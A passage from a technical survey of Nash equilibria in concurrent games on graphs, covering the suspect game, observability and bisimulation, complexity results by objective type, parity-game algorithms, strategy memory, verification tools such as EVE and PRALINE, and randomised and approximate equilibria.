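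where m[i → a] is the joint move m with player i's action replaced by a. Over a longer history, the suspects are the players who are suspects at every single step.

With a third device in the channel game, the state is s_i if device i alone sends, and s0 otherwise. Suppose that in some round device 1 was to send and the others were to wait.

| Next state | How one device could have caused it | Suspects |
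|---|---|---|
| s1 (as planned) | by keeping to the plan | 1, 2 and 3 |
| s0 | device 1 waited, or device 2 sent, or device 3 sent | 1, 2 and 3 |
| s2 | impossible: device 1 must wait and device 2 must send | none |
| s3 | impossible: device 1 must wait and device 3 must send | none |

While the play goes as planned, every player remains a suspect, because one who has followed the plan so far may still deviate later. If the play reaches s2, at least two devices have changed their actions. Nash equilibrium only rules out profitable deviations by a single player, so the strategies may prescribe anything after such a state.

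Later rounds can rule out suspects. Suppose s0 appears unexpectedly, all three devices should wait in the next round, and s3 follows. Only device 3 could have caused s3 by deviating alone, so it is the only suspect left.

In this game the devices can punish a deviation without knowing which of them deviated. Suppose all three are meant to send forever after an unexpected s0. Whichever device deviated, the other two then collide in every round, so the game stays in s0 and the deviator never delivers again. The other two also fail. Subgame-perfect equilibrium addresses whether they would really carry out such a threat.

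### The suspect game

A single punishment that works against every suspect does not always exist. To decide whether one does, Bouyer and colleagues turn the original game into a turn-based game between two new players, Eve and Adam. Eve tries to show that a given play π is an equilibrium outcome, and Adam tries to find a profitable deviation. A position (s, P) consists of a state s and a set P of suspects, and at the beginning P contains all the players. Each round has two steps:

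1. Eve proposes a joint move m that is legal in s.
2. Adam names the next state s′. The new position is (s′, P ∩ Susp((s, s′), m)).

If Adam names the state to which m leads, he obeys Eve, and P stays the same. Since P can only shrink, it eventually stops changing. Let λ be the set that remains, and let L be the set of players who lose on π. Eve wins if every player in both λ and L also loses on the sequence of states that Adam has named. In particular, she wins if no suspect remains. This winning condition depends on π only through L, and the positions and moves do not depend on π at all.

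A play π is an equilibrium outcome if and only if Eve can propose joint moves that produce π as long as Adam obeys, and still win whenever he disobeys. This is because strategy profiles and strategies for Eve are nearly the same, since both assign a joint move to each history of states.

Given an equilibrium, let Eve propose whatever the profile prescribes after each history. A player who remains a suspect forever could have produced the whole sequence of states by deviating alone. If she lost on π but won on this sequence, the deviation would be profitable, which is impossible in an equilibrium, so Eve wins. Conversely, given a winning strategy for Eve, let each player follow her own part of Eve's proposals. If one player deviates, she remains a suspect throughout the resulting play because she caused it alone. Eve wins that play, so the deviator gains nothing.

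With three devices, only device 1 wins on the play s0 s1 s1 s1 …, so L = {2, 3}. Eve keeps proposing that device 1 send and the others wait. If Adam names s2 or s3, no suspect remains and Eve wins. If he names s0, all three devices are suspects, and Eve proposes from then on that everyone send. One device alone cannot then change the next state, so Adam must name s0 forever or be left with no suspects. Devices 2 and 3 lose whether or not one of them deviates, so the play is an equilibrium outcome.

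Eve does not always have such a simple answer. The next game is adapted from an example in *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2018). Two visitors, players 1 and 2, each want to get into a building, and a guard, player 3, wants to keep both out. In the first round, each visitor chooses whether to ring the bell. If both ring or neither does, the building stays shut forever. If exactly one rings, the play moves to a gate, where all three players move at once. Each visitor shows one side of a coin, while the guard picks one visitor to check and guesses whether that visitor's coin shows heads or tails. If her guess is wrong, that visitor gets in. The other visitor cannot get in.

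Both visitors lose on the play where the building stays shut from the first round, so L = {1, 2}. To check whether this play is an equilibrium outcome, suppose Eve proposes that neither visitor ring.

1. Adam names the gate. Either visitor could have caused this by ringing, and the guard could not, so the suspects are 1 and 2.
2. Eve must now propose a move for the guard. Suppose it is to check visitor 1 and call heads.
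3. Adam names the state in which visitor 1 is inside. Visitor 1 could have caused this by showing tails, so he remains a suspect, and he has won. Eve loses.

If the guard checks visitor 2 instead, Adam lets visitor 2 in. Eve does no better by proposing at the start that both visitors ring, since Adam can again name the gate, with both visitors as suspects. So this play is not an equilibrium outcome. No play through the gate is an equilibrium outcome either, because if a visitor gets in, the guard would have done better with the other call, and if nobody does, the visitor she checked would have done better with the other side of his coin. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium.

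Now suppose the building has two gates that work in the same way. The play moves to the west gate if only visitor 1 rings and to the east gate if only visitor 2 does. When Adam names the west gate, visitor 1 is the only suspect. Eve proposes that the guard check visitor 2, and then visitor 1 cannot get in whatever he does. At the east gate, she proposes that the guard check visitor 1. Eve wins, so there is an equilibrium in which neither visitor rings and the building stays shut.

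A game usually has infinitely many plays, so testing them all is impossible. Bouyer and colleagues prove that this is unnecessary when the objectives depend only on which states occur and which recur forever. In that case, any payoff vector that an equilibrium produces is also produced by an equilibrium whose outcome is a finite beginning followed by a cycle that repeats forever. The beginning and the cycle each have at most |States|² states, which is 16 in the channel game with three devices. They construct this shorter play by cutting detours that visit no new states from the original play. After a deviation from the shorter play, the players copy what they would have done at the matching point of the original.

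### What the players can see

The building with one gate and the building with two gates are bisimilar. Two systems are bisimilar if we can pair their states, beginning with the two starting states, so that the same basic facts hold in paired states and the same joint move always leads from paired states to paired states. Here the single gate is paired with both the west gate and the east gate. Bisimilar systems satisfy the same LTL formulas, and model-checking tools rely on this when they merge duplicate states to save memory.

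Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues discovered that merging can destroy equilibria. For the property "nobody ever gets in", the answer to E-Nash is yes with two gates and no with one. With one gate there is no equilibrium at all, as in matching pennies, so the answer to A-Nash is yes for every property. A tool that merges the gates before looking for equilibria will therefore give wrong answers about the original building.

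The cause is the kind of information strategies may depend on. Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of history. A computation is the sequence of joint moves, a run is the sequence of states, and a trace is the sequence of basic facts that hold in those states. A run may not determine which player made which move, and a trace may not even determine which states the play visited, since the same facts can hold in several states.

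| Strategies depend on | Equilibrium with two gates? | Equilibrium with one gate? | Do bisimilar games always have the same equilibria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| computations | yes | yes | yes |
| runs | yes | no | no |
| traces | no | no | yes |

If strategies depend on computations, the guard knows who rang, and the number of gates does not matter. If they depend on traces, she cannot tell the two gates apart, so she must act the same way at both and cannot punish both visitors. Bisimilar systems have the same computations and traces, so in these two cases they offer the players the same strategies. If strategies depend on runs, the guard can use the second gate as a clue to who rang. She can then check visitor 2 at the west gate and visitor 1 at the east gate, which is impossible in a building with one gate.

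Giving strategies more information can add equilibria but never removes any. Every equilibrium in trace-based strategies corresponds to one in run-based strategies, and every equilibrium in run-based strategies corresponds to one in computation-based strategies. The extra information helps only the players who have to punish a deviator. It does not help the deviator herself, because the other players' strategies are fixed and she can plan her actions along the resulting play in advance.

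A player may see the actions of some players but not others. *Nash equilibria in games over graphs equipped with a communication mechanism* (Bouyer and Thomasset, 2019) describes such cases with a communication graph, in which an arrow from one player to another means that the second sees the first's actions and receives her messages. All players still see the states. With no arrows, this is the setting of the suspect game, and with all possible arrows, every action is visible.

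The example has five players, numbered 0 to 4. On the proposed play, players 2, 3 and 4 receive 1 each. If any one of them repeatedly deviates alone, all three receive 2. Players 0 and 1 always receive 0, but together they can send the play to a penalty state in which one of the three receives 0 and the other two receive 2. To deter a deviation, they must both know who deviated, because penalising the wrong player leaves the deviator with 2.

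- In the first graph, player 4 sees player 3, and player 0 sees player 4. If 3 deviates, 4 tells 0, who tells 1. If 4 deviates, 0 sees it and tells 1. If no report arrives, it must have been player 2.
- In the second graph, player 0 sees both 3 and 4 and tells player 1. Silence again points to player 2.
- In the third graph, player 0 sees only player 4. Nobody can tell players 0 and 1 whether 2 or 3 deviated.

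The proposed play is an equilibrium outcome with the first two graphs but not with the third. Bouyer and Thomasset also prove that a very simple protocol is enough. Whoever sees a deviation names the deviator at once, and everyone who hears the name passes it on. In earlier work on repeated games, players had to spell out the name through agreed sequences of ordinary actions. That takes time, and on a graph the play might meanwhile reach a region where the players can no longer punish the deviator.

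Players may not see the state. In Bouyer's model of public signals, every player receives the same signal after each move and otherwise knows only her own actions. A device on a wireless network, for instance, might learn the total load but not which other devices are connected. A deviation can then change the state without anyone else noticing. In one of Bouyer's examples, player 2 can secretly move the game to a different state, where players 1 and 3 must act exactly as they would have in the planned state. Bouyer extends the suspect game to this setting by also tracking the states the game might be in. The players still need not agree on who deviated, as long as their joint response punishes every relevant suspect.

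An analyst should therefore decide what the players can observe before computing any equilibria. If devices cannot see each other's actions, strategies based on computations may include threats that the devices cannot carry out. If they can, an analysis that uses strategies based on runs may miss some equilibria. Storing the last joint move as part of the state fixes the second problem, because a run then records every action. This enlarges the graph, and a tool must not then shrink it by merging bisimilar states. The EVE tool avoids this difficulty because Gutierrez and colleagues built it on a model of strategies in which bisimilar systems always have the same equilibria.

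## How hard it is to find a Nash equilibrium

The suspect game splits the search for an equilibrium into finding a suitable play and checking that the players can answer every deviation from it. The time both steps take depends mainly on the type of objective. All strategies here are pure, and the moves involve no chance. With chance moves or randomised strategies, some of the same questions become undecidable.

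Most results concern the constrained existence problem, the problem of deciding whether a game has an equilibrium in which specified players win, specified others lose, and the rest may do either. The table gives the results of Bouyer and colleagues, with the parity entry updated and a row for LTL added. P^NP_∥ is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with one batch of queries to an NP solver.

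| Objective | Who wins the zero-sum game? | Is there an equilibrium with the required winners and losers? |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Safety | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Büchi | P-complete | P-complete |
| Co-Büchi | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Parity | in P since November 2026 | P^NP_∥-complete |
| Rabin | NP-complete | P^NP_∥-complete |
| Streett | coNP-complete | P^NP_∥-hard, in PSPACE |
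| Muller | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| A deterministic Büchi automaton for each player | P-complete | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME |
| LTL formula | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

Three things in the table are surprising. With several players, reachability is harder than Büchi, although it looks like the simplest objective. Büchi and co-Büchi are duals in a zero-sum game, but with several players only Büchi stays in P. The exact complexity is known for Rabin but not for its dual, Streett.

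In turn-based games, the constrained problem is also NP-complete for reachability, safety and co-Büchi objectives and polynomial for Büchi objectives, according to the survey of results in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (Alluwaym, Main and Schewe, 2026), so simultaneous moves are not the reason for these complexities. Simultaneous moves do make it harder to decide whether any equilibrium exists when there are no requirements on it. A turn-based game always has one, but for concurrent games this question is as hard as the constrained problem for every objective in the 2015 table.

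### One bus, many passengers

Reachability is hard for reasons that have little to do with strategy. Suppose a bus passes n forks and never turns back. At each fork the driver goes left or right, and each passenger has a list of sights and wins if the bus passes at least one of them. The driver always wins, so has nothing to gain by deviating, and the passengers cannot deviate because they make no choices. Every route is therefore an equilibrium outcome.

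Deciding whether there is an equilibrium in which every passenger wins amounts to solving satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem. Each fork is a variable that is true if the bus goes left and false if it goes right, and each passenger's list is a clause such as "x₁ or not x₃ or x₇". A route on which every passenger wins is an assignment that makes every clause true. There are 2ⁿ routes, and no known method always avoids something like a search through them.

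The bus example also covers safety objectives. Each passenger now wants to avoid every sight on her list, and we ask for an equilibrium in which every passenger loses. A passenger loses if the bus visits at least one sight on her list, so the routes that qualify are exactly those that satisfied every passenger before.

With reachability objectives, the problem is in NP because a solution is short and can be checked in polynomial time. As the previous section explained, the outcome can be a beginning and a repeating cycle of at most |States|² states each. To check that no losing player can gain by deviating, it is enough to solve the suspect game for those players. Eve fails as soon as the play reaches the target of a losing player who is still a suspect, because Adam can obey her from then on and keep that player under suspicion forever. So Eve only has to avoid these positions, and this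 safety game can be solved in polynomial time.

This argument works only if the suspect game is small, which is not obvious, since n players have 2ⁿ possible sets of suspects. Suppose the play departs from Eve's proposal in state s and leaves a set P of suspects. Each suspect must have had at least two actions in s, or she could not have caused the departure, so the table has at least 2^|P| entries for s alone. All later sets of suspects are subsets of P, and P has 2^|P| subsets, so there are never more of them than entries in the table. This bound relies on the length of the table, which the first section described as a drawback.

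The running time is polynomial only in the size of this table, which grows exponentially with the number of players. A more compact encoding would not help, because the problem's complexity rises when the input is shorter.

### Why recurring goals are easier

Now let the bus run forever on a road network, and let each passenger want at least one sight on her list to keep coming back. These are Büchi objectives. The driver no longer has to choose between left and right for good, since he can take each in turn. A longer tour never makes a winner lose, so an algorithm can begin with the largest tour available and shorten it only where it must:

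1. Delete the target states of all players who are required to lose. The tour must not contain them, although the bus may pass them on its way there.
2. Split what remains into the largest regions in which every state can reach every other. For a region K, the losers are the players with no target in K. Discard K if one of them is required to win.
3. Delete from K every step at which a loser could deviate profitably, which the suspect game reveals.
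4. If there was nothing to delete and the play can reach K by safe steps, then touring K forever is an equilibrium outcome. If the play cannot reach K safely, discard K. If step 3 did delete something, return to step 2 with the remainder.

The procedure never discards an equilibrium, because a smaller tour inside K has at least as many losers as K, so a step that is unsafe for K is also unsafe for the smaller tour. Each round deletes something, which bounds the number of rounds. Step 3 takes little computation because Eve only needs to ensure that no losing suspect reaches their own target infinitely often. These conditions combine into one co-Büchi condition on the positions of the suspect game.

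In the channel game, the first region contains all three states and there are no losers, so the algorithm stops there with the payoff vector (1, 1). If device 2 is required to lose, step 1 deletes s2. The region {s0, s1} remains because device 1 can answer any deviation by sending forever, so the algorithm returns (1, 0), the payoff vector of profile B.

With co-Büchi objectives, each player wants certain states to stop recurring, so a longer tour can turn winners into losers. The algorithm would have to decide which states to leave out, and these decisions affect one another. They can encode satisfiability. Suppose a circuit passes one station per clause, and at each station the driver chooses which literal of the clause ("x" or "not x") to drive through. Every literal has its own player. The player for x loses if "not x" keeps recurring, and whenever the bus is at x she may divert it to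 a dead end where she wins. The driver wins only if the bus never ends up in a dead end. If the circuit uses both x and "not x" forever, the player for x loses and has a reason to divert the bus. In any equilibrium where the driver wins, the circuit must therefore use a consistent set of literals that satisfies every clause.

Bouyer and colleagues also allow each player several objectives and an order of preference among the possible results, much like the finer payoffs of Kupferman and colleagues. With Büchi objectives, the problem stays in P if players care only about the best objective they meet, but becomes NP-complete if they count how many they meet.

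When players have several reachability objectives, finding an equilibrium can be easier than solving the zero-sum game. Suppose a player is better off only when she reaches additional targets. Deciding whether she can force a visit to all the targets in a given set is PSPACE-complete, because she may have to plan the order of the visits against an opponent. Constrained existence is only NP-complete, because the other players can deter her by keeping her away from targets that she does not reach on the proposed play, which is again a safety game.

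### Parity, Rabin, Streett and Muller

For parity objectives, finding the play is at least as hard as for co-Büchi objectives, which are a special case. Checking deviations is also hard, because Eve must make the parity objectives of all losing suspects fail at once. This is a Streett condition, and deciding the winner of a zero-sum Streett game is coNP-complete.

The problem is in P^NP_∥, although an NP search that needs a coNP check for every candidate could in general fall in a larger class. An algorithm can do the checks in advance by asking the NP solver in one batch, for every position of the suspect game and every possible set of losers among its suspects, whether Eve wins. Because the list of suspects is short, there are only polynomially many such questions. The algorithm can then find a suitable play with one more question to the solver. This stays within P^NP_∥ because a fixed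 number of batches can be merged into one.

Rabin objectives work the same way, because a Rabin objective fails exactly when a Streett condition holds, and a conjunction of Streett conditions is itself a Streett condition. This fails for Streett objectives, whose negations are Rabin conditions, because a conjunction of Rabin conditions is not generally a Rabin condition. The known algorithm treats this conjunction as a Muller condition, which explains the gap between the lower and upper bounds in the table.

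Solving a game with Muller objectives is already PSPACE-complete in the zero-sum case, where the winner depends on exactly which set of colours recurs. If one player wins when all colours recur, the opponent can win only by eventually avoiding some colour forever. The standard algorithm therefore recursively solves smaller games, each without some of the colours, and combines the results. The recursion is no deeper than the number of colours, and the algorithm stores only one branch at a time, so it uses polynomial space even when it takes more than polynomial time. The same recursion handles the suspect game, since the set of recurring states and suspects determines whether Eve has won. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is at least as hard as solving a zero-sum game, because the coin construction from the previous section reduces the second problem to the first.

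The row for automata shows that the problem can be hard even when each player's automaton is small. If each player has her own Büchi automaton, an algorithm has to follow all the automata at once, and twenty automata with three states each have about 3.5 billion joint states. Deciding whether many deterministic automata accept a common input is a classical PSPACE-complete problem, and it reappears when one asks whether all players can win together.

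### Where parity games stand

The 2015 table lists zero-sum parity games in UP ∩ coUP. UP is the class of NP problems in which every yes-instance has exactly one valid proof. Problems in UP ∩ coUP are rare and often turn out to be easy.

In 2017, Calude and colleagues found a quasipolynomial algorithm that reads a play state by state and keeps a record of only about log n entries, which is enough to recognise that the play has closed a cycle good for one player. Its running time is about n^(log₂ d + 6) for n states and d priorities. Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2024) points out that the theorem also has consequences for checking formulas of the modal μ-calculus, a logic that many verification tools use.

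*Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, November 2025) presents a polynomial algorithm that runs in time proportional to n²(n + m) for n states and m edges. It repeatedly finds a region that one player surely wins, removes it and continues with the rest. The algorithm is wrong, and a game with five states shows why. The players are Even and Odd, and Even wins if the smallest recurring priority is even.

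| State | Priority | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | b |
| b | 3 | a or c, as Even chooses |
| c | 2 | d |
| d | 1 | e |
| e | 5 | d |

Odd wins from every state. If Even always returns from b to a, the smallest recurring priority is 3, and if she ever goes to c, it is 1. To find a region that Even wins, the algorithm first collects a and c, which have even priorities. It also accepts b, which has an odd priority, because Even can go from there to c, where the priority is lower and even. Next it discards c, since c leads to d, from which Even cannot return. It does not then reconsider b, because it computes the acceptable odd states only once, from the original graph. It therefore awards a and b to Even. The proof makes the same error when it assumes that the state with the lower priority is still in the region.

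This fits with experts still treating the problem as open through October 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model. Fortnow (2026) called the release a "treasure trove" in *Open No More*. Number 104 in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) gives quasipolynomial algorithms for parity games, stochastic games and mean-payoff games, in which players compete over the long-run average of rewards. The new results are those for mean-payoff and stochastic games, since the methods developed from 2017 onward had not carried over to them.

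Newer results superseded these bounds about a month later. The November 2026 algorithm of Lu, Xiao and Fang for discounted games puts parity games in P (see the first section). The polynomial algorithm for stochastic games that Kalai lists also covers mean-payoff games.

This changes only one entry in the table, the complexity of zero-sum parity games. The constrained problem for parity objectives remains P^NP_∥-complete. Its difficulty comes from choosing among plays and from punishing several suspects at once, and neither task amounts to solving a single parity game.

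### Equilibria worth having

A designer usually wants a good equilibrium, not just any equilibrium. Bhaduri studies two measures of quality, social welfare and Pareto optimality. The social welfare of a play is the number of players who win on it, and the first problem is to decide whether some equilibrium has social welfare of at least a given v. A payoff vector is Pareto optimal if no play, equilibrium outcome or not, has all the same winners and at least one more. The second problem is to decide whether some equilibrium has a Pareto-optimal payoff vector.

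| Objective | Social welfare at least v | Pareto optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi | in P | in P |
| Reachability, safety, co-Büchi | NP-complete | NP-hard, in P^NP |
| Parity | NP-hard, in P^NP_∥ | in P^NP |
| Muller | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Deciding whether some Nash equilibrium has social welfare at least v is no harder than constrained existence. This is plausible because an NP algorithm that guesses a play can also count its winners without increasing the complexity. Finding the largest possible welfare requires solving this problem only a few times, once for each step of a search over v.

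Pareto optimality may make the problem harder because it also depends on plays that are not equilibria. To confirm that a payoff vector is Pareto optimal, an algorithm must rule out every play with more winners, and there may be no short proof that none exists. The class P^NP in the table allows polynomially many queries to an NP solver, each of which may depend on earlier answers. Bhaduri's bounds leave open whether the problem is harder for reachability, safety and co-Büchi objectives, since it might still be in NP.

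An outcome can be Pareto optimal without having the highest social welfare. If either player 1 alone or players 2 and 3 together can win, both outcomes are Pareto optimal, but the second has higher social welfare. A game can also have equilibria, none of which is Pareto optimal. Suppose player 3, who always loses, can either stop the game, in which case nobody wins, or let players 1 and 2 play matching pennies, which one of them would win. Stopping is an equilibrium with social welfare 0, and no pure equilibrium leads to matching pennies. In the channel game, profiles C and D are Pareto optimal and have the highest social welfare, while A and B are not Pareto optimal and have lower social welfare.

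Both of Bhaduri's questions assume that the players will adopt the equilibrium a designer proposes. Condurache and others study the harder case in which a system must reach its goal in every equilibrium of the other agents. This resembles the difference between E-Nash and A-Nash.

### The price of temporal logic

With LTL goals, deciding whether a game has a Nash equilibrium is 2EXPTIME-complete. Gutierrez and colleagues note that this holds even for games with only two players, and for games written in compact notation instead of as an explicit table. The compact notation doesn't raise the complexity because the LTL formulas already make the problem so hard. If there are more than two players and they cannot fully observe the game, the problem is undecidable.

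Both exponentials arise in translating formulas to automata. For example, suppose a lock issues n-bit codes over time, and at some point somebody types a code. An LTL formula whose length grows only about as n² can express the property that the lock issued the typed code earlier.

- A nondeterministic automaton, which may guess, can pick out one issued code as the one that somebody will type later, remember its n digits and compare. It needs about 2ⁿ states.
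- A deterministic automaton cannot guess, so it must remember the whole set of codes issued so far. There are 2ⁿ codes and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) such sets. For n = 4 that is 65,536, and for n = 10 it is a number with 309 digits.

Ordinary model checking can use nondeterministic automata because it searches for a single bad run and can guess along the way. Solving a game requires a deterministic automaton because the future depends on what other players do, and a guess that is right for one of their choices may be wrong for another.

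Gutierrez and colleagues reduce the search for an equilibrium to parity games whose number of states N is doubly exponential in the input, while the number of priorities d is only exponential. Even a simple algorithm that takes N^d steps runs in doubly exponential time. For example, if N = 2^(2ⁿ) and d = 2ⁿ, then N^d = 2^(2ⁿ · 2ⁿ) = 2^(2²ⁿ). A polynomial algorithm for parity games would not move LTL into a lower class, because N itself is already doubly exponential.

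The formulas, not the system, cause this explosion. If the formulas stay fixed while the game grows, the automata also stay fixed, and the running time is polynomial in the size of the table. This helps when the specifications are short and the system is large.

Restricting the formulas is another way out. A GR(1) formula (short for "general reactivity of rank 1") has the form

(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F a_m) → (G F b₁ ∧ … ∧ G F b_k),

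where each a and b is a condition on the current state. It means that if all the a's keep recurring, so do all the b's. For a device on a shared channel, the a's might be "the power is on" and "the channel is free", and the b's "I deliver a message" and "my buffer is empty". G F s1 is the case without any a's. Requests and grants fit too, if the state records whether a request is pending.

The automaton for such a goal is small. It has two counters. One waits for a₁, then a₂, and so on up to a_m, then starts again, and the other does the same for the b's. The automaton assigns priority 0 whenever the b-counter completes a round, priority 1 when only the a-counter does, and priority 2 otherwise. The smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is then even exactly when the goal holds. With five a's and five b's, the two counters have 25 joint settings.

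Gutierrez, Najib, Perelli and Wooldridge showed in 2023 that if the players have GR(1) goals, E-Nash for an arbitrary LTL property is only PSPACE-complete, the same as model checking that property without any players. If the property is also a GR(1) formula, the problem can be solved in time polynomial in everything except the number of players. The time is exponential in the number of players because the algorithm tries every possible set of winners, which is feasible for five players but not for fifty.

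The restriction that lowers the complexity also limits what objectives can express. Neither "no collision ever" nor the property of the lock has this form. A designer can add a record of past collisions to the states, but for the lock the states would have to record the set of issued codes. This would make the game exponentially larger and bring back the exponential complexity.

### How much the players must remember

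Even when an equilibrium exists, playing it can take a lot of memory. In the general construction, each player tracks her position in the proposed play, which has a beginning followed by a repeating cycle. This takes at most 2|States|² memory states. After a deviation, she also tracks the suspects. Reachability and Büchi objectives require no further memory, because Eve's best move depends only on the current position in the suspect game. For Muller objectives, the punishment alone can require a number of memory states that grows factorially.

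Much less memory is often enough. In the channel game, suppose device 1 waits in s1 and sends in the other states, and device 2 does the opposite. This gives the same outcome as profile C, s0 s1 s2 s1 s2 …, without either device using memory. In other games, some outcomes require memory or randomness. Suppose one player repeatedly sends a token left or right from a junction, and two other players each want it to visit their own side infinitely often. A pure memoryless strategy always sends it the same way, so to let both win, she has to remember the last direction or toss a coin.

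Alluwaym and colleagues ask when players in turn-based games can play an equilibrium without using memory, if the profile has to meet no other condition. In their example, six players, a to f, stand in a circle in that order and pass a token to a neighbour. A player's neighbourhood is herself and the two players next to her. Players a, c and e each want the token to leave their neighbourhood, and b, d and f each want it to stay in theirs. They show that no pure memoryless profile is an equilibrium from every starting position.

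Up to symmetry there are two cases. In one, a, c and e all pass in the same direction, say a to b, c to d and e to f. Players b, d and f then do best to pass the token straight back, so it goes back and forth between two players. But a could win by passing to f instead, since f would pass the token to e, which is outside a's neighbourhood.

In the other case, a and c both pass to b, while e passes to f. Player f must pass back to e to keep the token near her. If d passes to c, then e can win by passing to d. If d passes to e, then a and c each have an escape route for the token, and b can return the token to only one of them. Whoever gets it back loses and would do better to pass it the other way.

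Randomizing solves the problem. If all six players choose a neighbour at random every time, the token eventually leaves each neighbourhood with probability 1. Players a, c and e then win, and none of b, d and f can keep the token near her by changing only her own strategy. Alluwaym and colleagues prove that memoryless randomized equilibria always exist in turn-based games with reachability objectives, safety objectives and the simplest Muller objectives, which include Büchi and co-Büchi, in any combination. Their algorithm finds a strategy profile in polynomial time that is an equilibrium from every state. For more complex Muller objectives, memoryless equilibria need not exist even if players randomize.

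The theorem does not make the constrained problem easy, because we cannot use its algorithm to choose which players win. At the junction, "always left" is also an equilibrium, as long as the player there does not care about the result.

### Tools

EVE, the tool for LTL goals described earlier, takes a system written in the Simple Reactive Modules Language. Each agent is a small program that reads shared variables and updates its own, so users don't have to write out the table of joint moves. EVE translates the goals into parity automata and then considers each possible set of winners. For each player outside the set, it solves a parity game to find where the others can punish her, and it deletes the moves that would let her escape punishment. It then searches what remains for a play on which everyone in the set wins. The winners' parity conditions together form a Streett condition, and a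 path that satisfies one is easy to find when there is no opponent.

EVE's strategies may depend on the players' actions, so the players always know who deviated. EVE can therefore solve one parity game for each losing player, whereas Bouyer and colleagues need a game with sets of suspects. Gutierrez and colleagues report that EVE compares favourably with other rational verification tools. The worst case is still doubly exponential, but parity games have long been easier to solve in practice than the theoretical bounds suggested.

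PRALINE, which Romain Brenguier presented in 2013, was the first tool to compute Nash equilibria in games on graphs. Each player assigns a whole number to every state instead of using a temporal-logic formula, and her payoff is the largest number that occurs infinitely often. The numbers 0 and 1 give a Büchi objective, and more numbers give ordered Büchi objectives where only the best one achieved counts. The equilibrium problem is in P for both, so this choice of objectives avoids the hard cases in the table. PRALINE builds the equilibrium strategies, and a user can play against them to test whether deviating raises a player's payoff.

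EVE and PRALINE can give different answers for the same system, because PRALINE's players see the states but not the actions. For example, the game of the guard and the two visitors, with a single gate, has an equilibrium in the strategies EVE uses but none in those PRALINE uses.

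## Randomised strategies: approximate, correlated and risk-sensitive equilibria

The strategies in the last two sections specify a single action after each history. If players can use only such strategies, some concurrent games, such as matching pennies, have no Nash equilibrium. A randomised strategy assigns a probability to each available action after each history, and the players draw their actions independently. A strategy profile therefore gives a probability distribution over plays, and a player's payoff is the probability that the play meets her objective. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise this probability by deviating alone.

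Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, but it has one if the players can randomise. When both toss fair coins, each wins with probability 1/2, and neither can improve on this by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies has an equilibrium in randomised strategies. His theorem does not cover games on graphs, because a player who moves forever has infinitely many pure strategies.

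In the channel game, profiles A to D remain equilibria. The payoff from a randomised deviation is an average of payoffs from pure ones, so a randomised deviation cannot succeed where all pure ones fail. In a new equilibrium, each device tosses a coin in every round to decide whether to send. In any round each device delivers with probability 1/4, so with probability 1 both deliver infinitely often. These strategies need no memory and no agreement about who goes first. If one device tosses coins, both succeed whether the other follows C, follows the mirror image of C or also tosses coins.

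### Hide-or-run

A runner hiding behind a wall wants to get home past an opponent who has one snowball. In each round she hides or runs, while he simultaneously waits or throws.

| Runner | Thrower | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | Wait | Another round begins |
| Hide | Throw | The snowball is gone and she walks home |
| Run | Wait | She gets home |
| Run | Throw | The snowball hits her and she never gets home |

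The runner wins if she gets home. Otherwise the thrower wins, even if she hides forever. Chatterjee and Henzinger use this game, without the story, in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games* to distinguish winning with probability 1 from winning with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

Suppose the runner runs with a small probability ε in each round. If the thrower never throws, she eventually runs and gets home with probability 1. If he throws in round k, he hits her only if she hid in the first k − 1 rounds and runs in round k, which has probability (1 − ε)^(k−1) · ε. This is at most ε, so she wins with probability at least 1 − ε whatever strategy he uses.

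No strategy guarantees her exactly 1. Fix any strategy of hers and look at what she does as long as nothing has happened. There are two cases:

- At some point she runs with positive probability. The thrower waits until the first round in which she does so, with probability p say, and throws in that round. He hits her with probability p.
- She never runs. The thrower never throws, and she never gets home.

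The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, even with randomised strategies. Suppose there were one, in which the runner wins with probability w. If w < 1, she could gain by switching to running with a probability ε smaller than 1 − w, since she would then win with probability at least 1 − ε > w. If w = 1, the thrower wins with probability 0, but by the two cases above he could gain by switching to a reply that wins with positive probability.

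Nash's proof needs payoffs that are continuous in the probabilities, but here the payoff jumps at ε = 0. Against a thrower who always waits, the runner wins with probability 1 for every positive ε and with probability 0 when ε is 0.

The game lacks an exact equilibrium partly because hiding forever counts as a win for the thrower. If he won only by hitting her, there would be an exact equilibrium in which she hides until he has thrown and he throws at once. She would get home, and he could not gain by changing his strategy, because she never runs before he has thrown.

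### Approximate equilibria

For a number ε > 0, a profile σ is an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. That is, for every player i with objective φ_i and every strategy σ′_i,

Pr(φ_i under (σ_−i, σ′_i)) ≤ Pr(φ_i under σ) + ε.

Hide-or-run has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, in which the runner runs with probability ε in each round and the thrower throws in the first round. The runner wins with probability 1 − ε and could gain only ε by hiding in the first round. The thrower wins with probability ε, the most he can get against her strategy.

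Each player can still gain something, though at most ε, by deviating from such a profile, so it is stable only if the players ignore gains of that size. It is stable enough when the effort of changing a program outweighs the gain. An ε-equilibrium need not be close to an exact equilibrium, since this game has ε-equilibria but no exact one.

Without chance moves and randomised strategies, every ε-equilibrium with ε < 1 is a Nash equilibrium, because a profitable deviation turns a loss into a win and so gains exactly 1. Matching pennies, for example, has no such ε-equilibrium in pure strategies.

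Chatterjee and Henzinger collect what is known about existence.

| Game | Objectives | Players | What always exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based, with chance moves | omega-regular | any number | a Nash equilibrium in pure finite-memory strategies |
| Concurrent | safety for everyone | any number | a Nash equilibrium |
| Concurrent | reachability for everyone | any number | an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0 |
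| Concurrent | omega-regular | two | an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0 |
| Concurrent | omega-regular | three or more | unknown |

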